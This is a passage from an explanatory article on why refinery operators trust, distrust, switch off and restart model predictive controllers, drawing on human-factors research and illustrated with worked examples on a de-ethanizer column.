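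That figure assumes that the operator never floods the column and has nothing else to do. Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point:

| Assumption | Break-even chance of a bad move per shift |
|---|---|
| As above | 4.8% |
| Operators running by hand flood the column on 2% of shifts | 6.8% |
| The operator stops half of the controller's bad moves before they do damage | 9.6% |
| Supervising the controller takes time worth $900 elsewhere on the unit | 3.0% |

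The last row reflects the argument in *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* that an aid "can (and should) go unused" when the work of setting it up, engaging it and disengaging it outweighs the benefit. An operator who has three other process columns to watch may therefore be right to switch off a controller that a less busy colleague should keep on.

The calculation is harder to apply on a real unit because nobody knows *p*. Even with no bad moves, an operator needs 61 shifts to be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 4.8 percent. At 15 shifts a month, that takes about four months, and by then the feed or the equipment may have changed.

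Operators can easily draw the wrong conclusion from shorter experience. If the true chance of a bad move in a shift is 2 percent, the controller is worth keeping, but about a third of operators would see at least one bad move in their first 20 shifts. If the chance is 10 percent, the controller should be off, but about one operator in eight would see none in 20 shifts.

### When the operator gets the blame

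The company keeps the $2,400, but the operator may have to explain a flooded column. An operator who shares the blame but not the gain has no financial reason to leave the controller on, however rarely it fails, so their break-even chance is zero.

A good controller makes the shift easier for most operators. Suppose the saved effort is worth $20 to the operator, and blame for a flooded column would be as unwelcome as losing $5,000. The operator then breaks even if the chance of a flood is 20 ÷ 5,000, or 0.4 percent, which is one shift in 250. If the true chance is 2 percent, the company expects to gain $1,400 a shift by leaving the controller on, but the operator expects to lose the equivalent of $80, so it is rational for the operator to switch it off.

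Blame has this effect only if the operator expects less of it in manual control. An operator who would flood the column just as often by hand, and get the same reprimand, might as well leave the controller on and have the easier shift. But Dzindolet and colleagues expect operators to overestimate their manual ability, as people do in many other tasks. Lee and See draw a further reason from the pasteurizer experiment that compared human and automated partners. People may feel that they share responsibility with a human partner but carry all of it when working with automation.

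Dzindolet and colleagues predict that severe penalties for failure will sometimes cause disuse, because people put more effort into doing the job themselves. They cite interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. The interviews fit the prediction but don't test it, since the soldiers may have turned the systems off because they worked badly.

People also reject good automation when there is no blame to avoid. In experiments described by Dzindolet and colleagues, students judged whether each of about 200 photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. They saw a computer's answer only after giving their own. Each then chose whether a small reward, a cafeteria coupon, would depend on their own answers or the computer's in ten randomly chosen trials. Among students who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81 percent still chose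 their own answers. Some students wrote that it seemed fairer for the reward to depend on their own work. An operator may feel similarly about running a column, although handing over a process unit is very different from choosing how to earn a coupon.

When other students saw the computer's answer first, they tended toward misuse. They made errors on 27 percent of the photographs that the computer got wrong, compared with 13 percent of those it got right. An MPC is closer to this second arrangement because it acts before the operator decides anything. The comparison between the two groups is indirect, since they took part in separate studies and made different kinds of choice.

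Blame can also lead operators to leave automation on when it should be off. Suppose the operator in the example has to justify every switch-off to a manager, and would pay $300 to avoid that conversation. Leaving the controller on is now worth $320 to the operator, so the break-even chance rises to 6.4 percent. If the true chance is 6 percent, the operator will leave the controller on even though it loses the company an average of $600 a shift.

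Something like this happened on the Washington subway in January 1996, when a train failed to stop at its last station, ran about 470 feet into the yard beyond and hit an empty train. *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996), a report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes the crash, which killed the moving train's operator. Managers had required trains to run only in automatic. *Blood on the Tracks*, a blog post that quotes the report, includes testimony from a staff member who could have told the operator to switch to manual. He said he didn't think he had an emergency that justified putting "my job on the line".

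In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, leaving the train in automatic was misuse, but the managers' rule was abuse and made the misuse likely. A refinery that punished every switch-off could expect the same result. Its service factor would be high, but operators would be afraid to stop the controller when it made a bad move.

### Calibrating trust

Operators who don't know a controller's failure rate have to act on how much they trust it. Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust and can lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is distrust and can lead to disuse.

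Poor calibration doesn't always change what an operator does. If the controller's true chance of a bad move is 2 percent and operators apply the company's switch-off threshold of 4.8 percent, an operator who believes the chance is 1 percent and another who believes it is 4 percent will both leave the controller on. An operator who believes it is 6 percent will switch it off. With a controller that almost never fails, an equally large error could leave the operator's decision unchanged.

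Lee and See add two qualities that trust should have. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the automation's capability changes. If the true chance of a bad move rises from 1 to 15 percent and the operator's estimate rises only from 3 to 4 percent, the operator will keep using a controller that has become dangerous. Specificity is whether trust follows the automation's performance in particular functions and at particular times, or only its overall record.

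Specificity can be worth a lot of money. Suppose the controller has a 1 percent chance of a bad move on most shifts, but a 15 percent chance on six of the month's 60 shifts because the ethane analyzer is unreliable. The average is 2.4 percent, so an operator who knows only the average will leave the controller on all month. The results of three policies are:

| What the operators do | Service factor | Expected gain for the month |
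|---|---|---|
| Leave the controller on throughout | 100% | $72,000 |
| Switch it off for the six shifts with a bad analyzer | 90% | $102,600 |
| Switch it off for six other shifts | 90% | $60,600 |

The most profitable policy and the least profitable one have the same service factor, and a policy with a perfect service factor earns $30,600 less than the most profitable one. An engineer can't tell correct use from disuse without knowing the state of the plant at each switch-off. Replaying the shift on a simulator may not settle the question either, because a simulator that uses the controller's own model will also omit the fouled condenser or faulty analyzer that made the operator switch the controller off.

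Operators need information about the process to calibrate their trust, and automation can take some of it away. Lee and See quote an operator, interviewed by Zuboff, who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the color of its fire. After computers arrived, he worked away from the boiler and felt uncomfortable without those signs. Such an operator has lost an independent check on the instruments the controller uses.

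Lee and See also caution against treating an expected-value calculation as a description of how people behave. It can show how much a person ought to trust, but experts seldom make such calculations consciously, and feelings strongly affect how much people trust. For example, an operator who has just watched a column flood is unlikely to think of it as one bad shift in 50.

### Objections to the four terms

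Critics object that similar terms in accident research are circular. Dekker's *The danger of losing situation awareness* repeats John Flach's parody of such reasoning, in which people lost awareness of a situation because they were complacent, and investigators know they were complacent because they lost awareness. "Disuse" could be circular in the same way, since an engineer who attributes a controller switch-off to disuse has only renamed the event.

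The definition Dzindolet and colleagues use avoids this circularity because it compares gains and losses that can in principle be measured separately from the switch-off. But it only classifies the decision, so the engineer still has to find the cause, which might be a missed training session, fear of blame or a correct controller move that looked wrong to the operator.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. Dekker calls "loss of situation awareness" a judgment made after the event by people who know more than those involved did. An engineer who spends two days tracing a feed cut to a distant column and then calls the switch-off disuse is making the same kind of judgment about an operator who had a few minutes to decide.

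Even a correct decision to switch off a controller will usually look wrong afterwards. If a controller earns $2,400 a shift but has a 10 percent chance each shift of making a $50,000 mistake, leaving it on loses $2,600 a shift on average, so the operator should switch it off. Yet on nine shifts out of ten the controller would have made no mistake, and anyone reviewing one of those shifts would find that switching it off had lost $2,400. To judge the decision fairly, reviewers have to consider what the operator could have known at the time and how often such a controller makes mistakes.

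Misuse and disuse are also things operators do, so the terms direct attention to the person at the console. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how investigations of military air crashes in 1947 blamed the pilots because other pilots had flown the same aircraft safely and the information needed to do so was available in the cockpit. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones then studied pilots at work and found that the instruments and controls systematically led them into mistakes. The argument used against the pilots could easily be used against an operator who switches off a controller, since other shifts run it and the active limit was somewhere on the screen.

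Parasuraman and Riley's scheme covers the decisions of designers and managers under abuse. Later work often gives this category less attention. Dzindolet and colleagues' framework and Lee and See's review both concentrate on misuse and disuse. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, defends the idea of situation awareness by arguing that systems lose it, not people. Disuse could likewise be attributed to the plant as a whole when a controller is off because its analyzer is faulty, its engineer has left and nobody trained the night shift.

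The four terms also assume a clear choice between on and off. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance is often a matter of degree but treat it as a choice between two states to keep the discussion manageable. That simplification fits MPC badly, because an operator can clamp a few limits and leave the controller on. Clamping the steam while the analyzer is unreliable is correct use, but leaving the clamp on for a month after the repair is disuse, even though the operator has done nothing new.

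A plant can still use these terms without blaming anyone if it treats each switch-off as a possible fault report. Boder sees a related advantage in locking most of the limits, because the engineers then have to deal with the problem when operators switch the controller off.

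## Switching to manual during plant upsets

Some switch-offs need little investigation because they follow an upset, such as a pump trip or a cooler failure, that the controller can do nothing useful about. Engineers design MPC for normal operation, so in an upset the operator usually takes over, often with alarms sounding and only a few minutes to act.

### Where the model stops applying

Desborough and Miller say operators leave MPC off during start-up and shutdown because it often has a low turndown ratio, the highest rate at which something works divided by the lowest. If engineers tested the de-ethanizer at feeds between 70 and 110 t/h, the controller's turndown ratio is about 1.6, but a start-up begins at zero feed. At 20 t/h the steam valve is nearly closed, and a tonne of steam affects the ethane far more than the model predicts. The operator's goals are also different. For the first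 few hours, the operator wants to warm the column slowly and get liquid onto the trays, and the optimizer's price for extra feed is irrelevant to both goals.

MPC can in principle handle upsets if engineers design it for them. *Model Predictive Control for Ethylene Oxide Plant Upset Mitigation* describes simulated tests of whether a controller would keep the plant within its explosion limits after sudden failures of a stripping column and of the reactor's cooling. But on a working refinery, engineers can't cause a cooling failure to measure the gains during one, so the models for such conditions have to come from theory.

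### What happens when a pump trips

Suppose the de-ethanizer is running at its best point, with the ethane at its limit of 1.0 percent and the pressure drop at its limit of 28 kPa. Then the pump that removes product from the bottom of the column trips. The ethane analyzer takes its samples from the product line, and this simple controller has no limit on the liquid level.

| Minutes after the trip | On the column | In the controller |
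|---|---|---|
| 0 | Liquid starts to collect at the bottom | No change |
| 1 to 5 | The analyzer keeps repeating its last reading | It accepts the reading as good |
| 6 | The analyzer reports a fault | It drops the ethane and solves again |
| 7 onward | The bottom keeps filling | It raises the feed and cuts the steam |

The ethane limit was the only reason to spend money on steam. Without it, the optimizer maximizes 30*f* − 20*s* subject only to the pressure drop limit, 0.2*f* + 2*s* ≤ 0. If the steam can fall by at most 2 t/h, the best solution is to cut it by 2 t/h and raise the feed by 20 t/h. The controller calculates a gain of $640 an hour, but it is sending more liquid into a column that can't empty. An operator who sees the feed rising should switch the controller off.

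Engineers can prevent this mistake by adding a level limit, or by marking the ethane reading as critical so that the controller shuts off when the reading is lost. Foreseeing every combination of lost variables on a large unit is harder, and some of the unexpected moves that Forbes and colleagues warn about may be wrong. *Advanced Process Control for the Process Industry*, a blog post by the vendor Yokogawa, says MPC is popular partly because it can run in a "crippled mode" with some variables off-line. That is useful when one analyzer is out for maintenance and the rest of the plant is steady, but in an upset, the fault that removes a measurement may also have changed what the controller should do.

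An upset can remove MVs too. If the steam flow meter goes out of range, the steam loop can't compare the flow with its setpoint, so the control system automatically puts the loop in manual. Engineers call this shedding. The MPC can then adjust only the feed, as when the steam valve was sticking, so it has to make larger feed moves. A controller can also shed as a whole, returning all its loops to the operator.

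### When no solution satisfies every limit

Even after every measurement is restored, the controller may be unable to satisfy all its limits. Suppose a spare pump is now running and the analyzer works again. The ethane is at 2.0 percent, the pressure drop is at 27 kPa, and the feed rate is 10 t/h above its low limit.

To meet both CV limits, the controller would have to cut the feed by 13.3 t/h and add 1.8 t/h of steam. It can cut only 10, so it has to exceed one of the limits:

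- If it respects the pressure drop, it can add 1.5 t/h of steam, and the ethane settles at 1.2 percent.
- If it respects the ethane, it has to add 2 t/h of steam, and the pressure drop settles at 29 kPa.

The controller prioritizes its limits in an order set by engineers, who may have been thinking of small, brief violations and judged a slightly impure product worse than a slightly high pressure drop. When the column is close to flooding, the operator may prefer to accept a less pure product to keep the pressure drop down.

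The operator can also do things that the controller can't, because an MPC can only adjust its own MVs within their limits. The operator can send the product to an off-specification tank, which makes the ethane limit irrelevant for an hour, and may be able to get the feed reduced below the controller's limit by calling the unit upstream. If neither works, the operator can shut the column down.

### Why manual feels safer, and when it is worse

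The operators who told Nash they felt safer in control were explaining why they tend to put single loops in manual near a limit. Their reason applies at least as well to an MPC during an upset. An operator who moves one valve and waits can connect the result to that move, but when a controller adjusts ten setpoints at once, it is much harder to tell the effects of the fault from the effects of the adjustments.

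But people don't always choose manual when something fails. *Understanding Is Key* reports that participants in the pasteurizer experiments used even unreliable automation when they could no longer manage the plant by hand, for example during faults. It adds that operators are more likely to stop using automation if it makes a wrong decision that causes more problems when they are already overloaded. The controller that raised the feed after the pump trip would be a good example.

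Manual operation is also hardest for people who rarely do it. Bainbridge (1983) described leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions as the "classic" approach, and argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Richard McCormick, whose firm Mick Automation installs advanced control, told Control Global that operators quickly lose the feeling for how far to move the manipulated variables once MPC is off.

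In the textbook step response from the first section, a one-unit move eventually raises the CV by 5, but by only 1.86 after ten minutes. An operator who needs a rise of 5 and has forgotten how slow the process is may conclude that the move was too small and add a second unit. The CV then eventually rises by 10, twice the intended amount, and the operator has caused a second upset while dealing with the first.

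How often this happens on real plants is much less clear. Desborough and Miller cite a 1999 estimate that incidents traced to abnormal situations, and the alarm floods that follow them, had cost the petrochemical industry more than $40 billion. That figure doesn't separate incidents that manual control made worse from those it contained. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know which mode the relevant control loops were in before and during each incident, what the operator did, and what the automation would have done instead.

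*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, describes a study in which graduate students shut down a simulated reactor at five levels of automation. At higher levels, the students generally performed better and had less work, but they were less aware of what was happening. This suggests that manual control isn't necessarily safer, and that people who have been relying on automation may know less about the plant when they have to take over. It doesn't suggest that a refinery should leave its MPC on during a shutdown, because the automation in the study was designed for shutdowns.

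An experiment with drivers measured how relying on an alert affects braking time when the alert fails. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, had 20 students follow another car in a simulator, using a cruise control that braked too weakly to stop them in an emergency. Before they had any alert, they took 1.62 seconds on average to brake when the car ahead slowed sharply. After several correct alerts, they took 1.29 seconds. When the alert then failed to sound, they took 2.63 seconds, about one second longer than with no alert system.

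Ten of the students had a second missed alert on the next trial. They reacted in 1.73 seconds, compared with 3.25 for the first miss, so one failure was enough to make them watch the road again. But their ratings of the alerts recovered quickly once the alerts were working, and the researchers warn against assuming that people stay vigilant. An operator who expects the MPC or an alarm to catch a rising level could also react late the first time it doesn't, although operators usually have minutes to respond to a problem in a column, rather than the seconds a driver has.

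### Who should act when time is short

If the bottom of the de-ethanizer has room for ten minutes of liquid and the operator needs eight to find the cause, there is little time left to fix it. One solution is to let automation act first. Inagaki and colleagues use a ten-level scale of automation, to which they add a level between 6 and 7. For a feed cut after the pump trip, the middle of the scale would look like this:

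| Level | What the automation does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Suggests the cut and makes it if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto the cut, then makes it |
| 6.5 | Tells the operator about the cut and makes it at once |
| 7 | Makes the cut, then tells the operator |

A two-minute veto period at level 6 uses a fifth of the available time. Level 6.5 avoids that delay, and the researchers introduced it so that necessary emergency actions would not surprise people. An ordinary MPC behaves most like level 7, because it changes its setpoints without asking and the operator usually has to work out the reason from the screen afterwards.

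Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied whether people accept automation that can take over decisions when time is critical. Participants rated their trust in it as its reliability varied. As in the pasteurizer experiments, trust fell when the automation made mistakes. Two other results bear more directly on MPC:

- Trust fell when a participant disagreed with the automation, even if the automation was right.
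- When the automation took safety actions without letting people intervene, trust held up if it was 100 percent reliable. If it was highly but not perfectly reliable, trust tended to fall.

The pasteurizer experiments didn't test for this drop in trust after a disagreement. The drop supports the view that a correct but unexplained feed cut can damage an operator's trust in a controller that is working properly. The paper's summary doesn't give the sizes of these effects, so they can't be used to predict how much one such cut would reduce trust. The same three researchers published a journal article in 2000 that also covered trust and time-critical faults.

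The result for actions people can't stop is a problem for plant designers, because no controller that depends on field instruments is 100 percent reliable. People may also dislike being overruled even when it helps them. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2014 driving study in which a system that took over the steering was best at avoiding collisions, but skilled drivers rated it lower than systems that only warned them or stiffened the wheel.

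Plants already let separate safety systems trip equipment at fixed limits without operator approval. These systems are designed to do a few simple things very reliably. An MPC depends on hundreds of models and dozens of instruments, so the case for giving it the same authority is much weaker. That is a good reason to let operators switch it off in an upset.

### Switching the controller back on

The first requirement for returning to automatic is that the valves don't jump. Suppose the operator has been holding the steam valve at 45 percent, where it passes 9 t/h, and the loop still has its old setpoint of 12 t/h. A typical controller sets the valve position by adding two terms, a proportional term based on the present error and an integral term built up from past errors. If the controller opens the valve by 5 percentage points for each t/h of error, the proportional term contributes 15 points.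 If the integral term is still at 52 from before the upset, the valve jumps to 67 percent as soon as the operator selects automatic.

Bumpless transfer prevents the jump. While the loop is in manual, the control system keeps recalculating the integral term so that the total matches the valve position. Here it would set the term to 30, because 15 + 30 = 45. Many systems also make the setpoint follow the measured flow during this time. The setpoint is then 9 at the moment of transfer, so the error is zero and the valve doesn't move until someone enters a new setpoint.

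When an MPC is switched back on, it must likewise start each MV from its loop's current setpoint. It also needs a record of recent moves, including those made while it was off, so that it can include their remaining effects in its predictions. In the textbook example, ten minutes after the operator makes a one-unit move, the CV has risen by 1.86 and will rise by another 3.14 without further action. A controller with no record of that move may treat the CV as settled and make an unnecessary correction.

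Bumpless transfer only smooths the first moment. If the upset left the feed 30 t/h below the best rate, the controller will start raising it as soon as it is on, and an operator who has just stabilized the column may not welcome that. Before restarting a controller, the operator therefore has several things to do:

1. Confirm that the failed equipment is running and that the unit is back in the range where the model applies.
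2. Check the instruments that failed or read strangely, if necessary against a laboratory sample.
3. Return the regulatory loops to automatic, then let them accept setpoints from the MPC.
4. Review the limits, including any that someone narrowed during the upset.
5. Restore the dropped variables, switch the controller on and watch its first moves.

Several of these steps call for judgment. If the operator restarts the controller too early, it may respond to the tail end of the upset and make the upset worse. The operator also has to decide which emergency limits to keep. If the spare pump has only 80 percent of the main pump's capacity, the operator needs to keep the temporary feed limit until the main pump is repaired. Keeping it after that would be an ordinary clamp.

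### Whether the effort of restarting keeps controllers off

An operator can switch a controller off in one action, but switching a ten-MV controller back on could take 31 steps: returning ten loops to the right mode, checking twenty MV limits and pressing the switch. That count excludes any checks of the CVs. This effort could plausibly keep controllers off long after an upset is over. That would follow from Parasuraman and Riley's argument about the effort of changing modes, and it fits Forbes and colleagues' warning about controllers left off for the rest of the shift.

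Evidence to test this explanation is hard to find. Oil & Gas Journal's account of controllers that plants shut off and later recommission leaves out how long each cycle lasts and what started it. Gao and Lee's threshold model is a rival explanation, because it predicts that people will stay in manual after a repair even when switching back takes no effort.

Plants could settle the question from their own records. Desborough and Miller note that most control systems log alarms, operator interventions and configuration changes. An engineer could measure the time between the end of each upset and the controller's restart, then see what predicts it:

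| If the main reason is | The log should show |
|---|---|
| Too many steps | Longer delays when more loops and variables need restoring |
| Distrust | Longer delays when the controller made a strange move before the switch-off |
| A busy operator | Restarts soon after alarms and manual changes die down |
| Waiting for an engineer | Restarts concentrated on weekday mornings |

Operators may leave advanced process control off after an upset because restarting it takes too many steps, or because they distrust it. The reason affects what a plant should spend money on. A button that restores all the loops at once would help if the steps are the problem, but would do little for operators who distrust the controller.

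Delays in turning the controller back on can be expensive even when upsets are rare. The invented controller in the previous section earned $2,400 per 12-hour shift, or $200 an hour. If a plant has four upsets a month and each ends halfway through a shift, leaving the controller off until the next shift loses 24 hours of control a month, worth $4,800. The monthly service factor falls by only 3.3 percentage points, so a manager might not notice.

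Operators may not need to switch everything off. O'Hara and Higgins describe a study in which students supervised three drones and could choose how much to automate. When something unexpected happened, they took manual control of the affected tasks and automated more of the others. Having more choices improved their overall performance but didn't significantly improve how they handled the unexpected event. On a process unit, this approach works only if the affected part can be separated from the rest, and the de-ethanizer's two MVs can't be separated this way.

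A restart can also happen in stages. When O'Hara and Higgins visited the reactor company NuScale in 2016, its unfinished design divided start-up into automatic sequences. Operators would check that each one had worked before starting the next. An MPC could follow the same pattern by returning the loops first, then showing the operator its planned setpoint changes and making them only after the operator agrees. The operator would still have to judge whether the column was ready, but wouldn't have to remember 31 steps after a difficult night.

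## Training, involvement and ownership as remedies

An operator has to know roughly what the controller will do next to judge whether the unit is ready for it. Much of the advice on keeping controllers in use is therefore about the people who work with them. Practitioners recommend that companies ask operators how they run the unit before the controller is designed, train every shift, and make someone responsible for the controller after the project ends. This advice is sensible, but almost all the evidence for it comes from engineers and consultants describing their own work.

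### Where operators come into a project

Yokogawa's *Shell Deer Park Refinery Benefits from Advanced Process Control Application* lists the company's work on a controller for a delayed coker, a unit that turns heavy residue into lighter products and solid coke. Yokogawa ran step tests, built the models and had Shell accept them, prepared the controller for use, trained operators and engineers, commissioned and tuned the controller, and reviewed the results. The list first mentions operators after the models are finished, though Shell's staff may have consulted them sooner. Mark Darby, a consultant interviewed for Control Global's *Model Predictive Control*, wants operators involved from the day the project team arrives. He says operators are the best source on how the plant runs and need to be convinced that the controller will help them.

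Boder advises engineers to sit down with several shift operators while designing the controller and ask how they run the unit by hand: which MVs they use, which constraints they watch and how they relieve them.

On the de-ethanizer, operators might mention the valve that supplies cooling water to the condenser, because the column's pressure climbs once that valve is fully open. Suppose the valve can open by another 12.5 percentage points. Each extra t/h of feed uses 0.5 points, and each extra t/h of steam uses 5. The optimizer's usual solution, 30 t/h more feed and 1 t/h more steam, would need 20 points. If engineers add the valve position as a CV, the solution becomes 20 t/h more feed and 0.5 t/h more steam, worth $590 an hour instead of $880. The plant could never have earned the $880, because the valve would have been fully open before then, and an operator would probably have switched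 the controller off as the pressure climbed.

The design team also has to decide what the controller should optimize. Darby gives the example of whether to maximize the feed rate, which affects how much raw material the site needs and how much product it has to store or sell. If the team designs the controller to maximize feed when the planners don't want more, operators will have to clamp the feed rate themselves.

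Plant tests come next. Before they start, Darby says, engineers should find and fix valves that stick badly, delaying the project if necessary. Greg McMillan, who interviewed him, adds that the tests themselves reveal faulty instruments and badly tuned loops, and recommends at least one step in each direction at each operating point. Boder warns that the software can derive a model that fits the data but is wrong, for instance because of meter errors, so someone has to check that each model makes sense for the process. Operators can help, since anyone who has run the column knows that more steam should lower the ethane.

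The finished controller can then read the plant every minute and show its calculated moves on the screen without sending them to the regulatory loops. Operators can see what it would have done and object before it does any harm. This trial can miss faults because the plant is following the operator's moves and not the controller's. For example, if a wrong steam gain would make the controller cycle, its moves can still look reasonable until engineers connect it.

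When engineers do connect the controller, they can begin with a few MVs and narrow limits, then widen the limits as the operators gain confidence. If nobody finishes widening them, the plant will be left with a clamped controller. Forbes and colleagues say operators scrutinize an MPC closely at this stage because it is taking over tasks they used to do, and that they lose confidence if engineers don't correct its faults early.

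### Training every operator

Boder describes two ways to train operators. In the first, an engineer sits with each operator at the control panel during a shift and explains how the controller works and how to switch it on and off, change limits and drop non-critical variables. In the second, operators spend a day away from shift duty in a classroom with a process simulator. He recommends the classroom day as a supplement to training at the panel, not a substitute for it.

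Engineers can easily miss people when training operators. If a plant has four crews, each with three people who can run the panel, an engineer who visits every crew once and trains the panel operator on duty has trained only four of the twelve, even though the project file will show all four shifts as complete. Boder has met operators who missed the training because they were on a long break, and others who normally work outside on the unit and had come in to provide cover. He recommends keeping a list of names as well as shifts.

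In *The Route to Model Predictive Control Success* (McMillan and Weiner, 2013), Dennis Cima, who managed Chevron's process control network, says that a company committed to making MPC work should require operators to be proficient in it to be certified. An operator who joins the crew two years after the project would then have to learn the controller before qualifying.

Big West Oil turned the models in its refinery's controllers into an offline simulator for training operators, according to a 2025 article in the refining magazine PTQ. New operators used to learn by shadowing others, so their knowledge depended on whoever taught them. On the simulator, operators practiced responding to feed changes, cooling failures and limits on reflux, and competed for the best economic result. The article, written by one author from the refinery and one from Imubit, which sold it the AI-based controllers,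 reports that console operators had already begun to see that several small simultaneous adjustments could work better than one change followed by another sample. People used to single loops find this idea the hardest to accept.

Training of this kind can teach operators what the controller will do, but not when the controller is wrong. If the model omits the condenser, the simulator will too, and an operator who wins the competition will have learned to overload the condenser.

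Training also cannot repair equipment. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* repeats a claim that as many as 60 percent of automated control loops worldwide perform badly because operators don't understand and handle them well. The claim is hard to reconcile with the surveys of single loops described earlier, which often found sticking valves and poor tuning. A plant that accepted it might train operators when a valve needed repair.

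### One large controller or several small ones

Boder says that operators often switch off a whole controller over one fault, so they are more likely to switch off a large controller unnecessarily than a small one.

Suppose a unit's control scheme uses 20 measurements, and on any shift each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a way that makes the operator switch off the controller that uses it. A single controller using all 20 would run through 82 percent of shifts without being switched off. If engineers divided the measurements equally among four controllers, each would run through 95 percent. If a controller earns nothing on a shift when it is switched off, dividing it is worthwhile as long as the four small controllers, when all are running, together earn at least 86 percent of what the large one earns when running.

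Whether they can earn that much depends on the unit. Canney, whose employer sold such controllers, wrote in Oil & Gas Journal in 2003 that single refinery applications could have 50 or more MVs and that the economic benefits generally scale with the number of MVs. Darby agrees that a bigger controller is better at maximizing profit when the unit is up against constraints, and adds that it can prepare earlier for planned changes in feed. Suppose an upstream controller plans to raise the feed to a column by 1 t/h every minute for ten minutes. A separate controller on the column receives only the present feed rate, so it plans for an increase of 1 t/h and has to revise its plan nine times. A combined controller would prepare for all ten increases from the start.

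Darby, however, says the industry has learned since the 1990s that bigger controllers are harder to build and maintain, partly because their gains have to be consistent. Forbes and colleagues say companies often split very large MPCs because these controllers are difficult to maintain and operate.

Cima said Chevron would combine the controllers for a reactor and the distillation columns after it if a limit in the columns held back the whole unit. By that rule, the Burnaby cracking unit needed a large controller, since its de-ethanizer could limit the feed at the front end. But operators find this kind of connection the hardest to see, so a plant that chooses a large controller for good economic reasons will need to spend more on training and displays.

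Some software offers a compromise. Boder says certain packages let engineers divide a large controller into sub-controllers, and Darby says newer tools let a plant start with small controllers and combine them later. If operators can switch off one sub-controller and leave the rest running, the plant keeps the coordination on normal days and loses less of it when an instrument fails.

### Free limits and locked limits

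Most plants let operators change limits freely, while a few lock all but the essential ones. Boder describes these as two schools of thought and says the better approach depends on the site and its operators. Locking prevents clamping and forces engineers to respond when operators switch the controller off, but it may discourage good operators from being creative and thinking about which constraints are active. In 2013, Darby reported a tendency to let operators change fewer limits, for much the same reasons.

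The argument for locking limits holds only if an engineer will respond. Suppose an operator on a Friday night worries that the de-ethanizer is about to flood. If the operator can change the limits, he or she can lower the pressure-drop limit from 28 to 26 kPa, and the controller still earns $687 an hour, down from $880. If the limit is locked, the operator has to accept the risk or switch the controller off and earn nothing from it until an engineer returns on Monday. At a site with no control engineer, the controller may stay off indefinitely.

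If operators can change the limits freely, the controller may stay on but earn little. The same operator could cap the feed at its present rate, and the controller would earn $10 an hour while still looking healthy in the monthly report. A controller with locked limits would earn far more, even if it were off for half the month.

### Experiments on adjusting an algorithm

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied a similar choice in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a math test, from nine facts about each student. Participants had to choose in advance between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. They randomly assigned how much each person could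 change the model's forecasts if they chose them. A second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted change.

| Study | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
| Online | None | 47% |
| Online | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
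| Online | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| Online | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |

People wanted some control but hardly cared how much they had. They also made more accurate forecasts when they could adjust the model, because more of them used it.

A third study, with 818 people online, tested whether this lasted once people had seen their errors. In the first of two rounds, some had to use the model unchanged, while others could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles or as much as they liked. Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for the second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30 percent chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had been forced to in the first round. The people forced to use the model unchanged hadn't made any forecasts of their own, so they had less reason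 to doubt themselves, which may explain part of the difference.

Small adjustments made little difference to accuracy. In the second round, people who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who used the model alone (18.2). People who could change it freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts by 24.5. These groups had chosen their own methods, but people who had been offered limited adjustment also did better overall than those offered unlimited adjustment.

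A fully locked controller resembles the condition with no changes, in which people most often rejected the model, while letting operators set the limits freely resembles unlimited adjustment, which people accepted but used badly. The experiments therefore suggest letting operators move each limit by a small amount, with the software keeping a minimum gap between the high and low limits so that nobody can clamp a variable. On the de-ethanizer, engineers might let operators set the pressure-drop limit anywhere from 26 to 28 kPa. If operators always chose 26, the controller would earn 78 percent as much as before while it was running. The plant would break even if, given this freedom, operators left the controller on 90 percent of the time instead of 70.

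The percentages may not hold in a control room. The participants were students and online workers, and Dietvorst and colleagues say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative. Participants also had to commit themselves before they started, whereas an operator can switch a controller off at any moment. And they knew nothing about the students in the forecasting task that the model didn't know. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that when people have important information the algorithm lacks, tight restrictions may not improve the results. An operator who knows that the ethane analyzer is faulty needs to do more than move a limit by 2 kPa, so any scheme that allows small adjustments would also have to let operators drop a variable or switch the controller off.

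People are also more willing to use human forecasts when they can adjust them. In a further study, letting people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 percent, and the share choosing an algorithm's from 46 to 69 percent. Operators might therefore object just as much to fixed setpoints from an engineer. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) fits this result, as it includes a desire for agency among the causes of people's reluctance to use algorithms.

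Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found no general reluctance to rely on algorithms. Lay people in their six experiments preferred algorithmic to human judgment. The two findings are compatible, because in earlier work by Dietvorst and his colleagues, most people chose an algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance and turned against it after seeing it make mistakes. Operators regularly see a controller make mistakes, so they are more like the people who had seen the algorithm err.

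### Who looks after the controller

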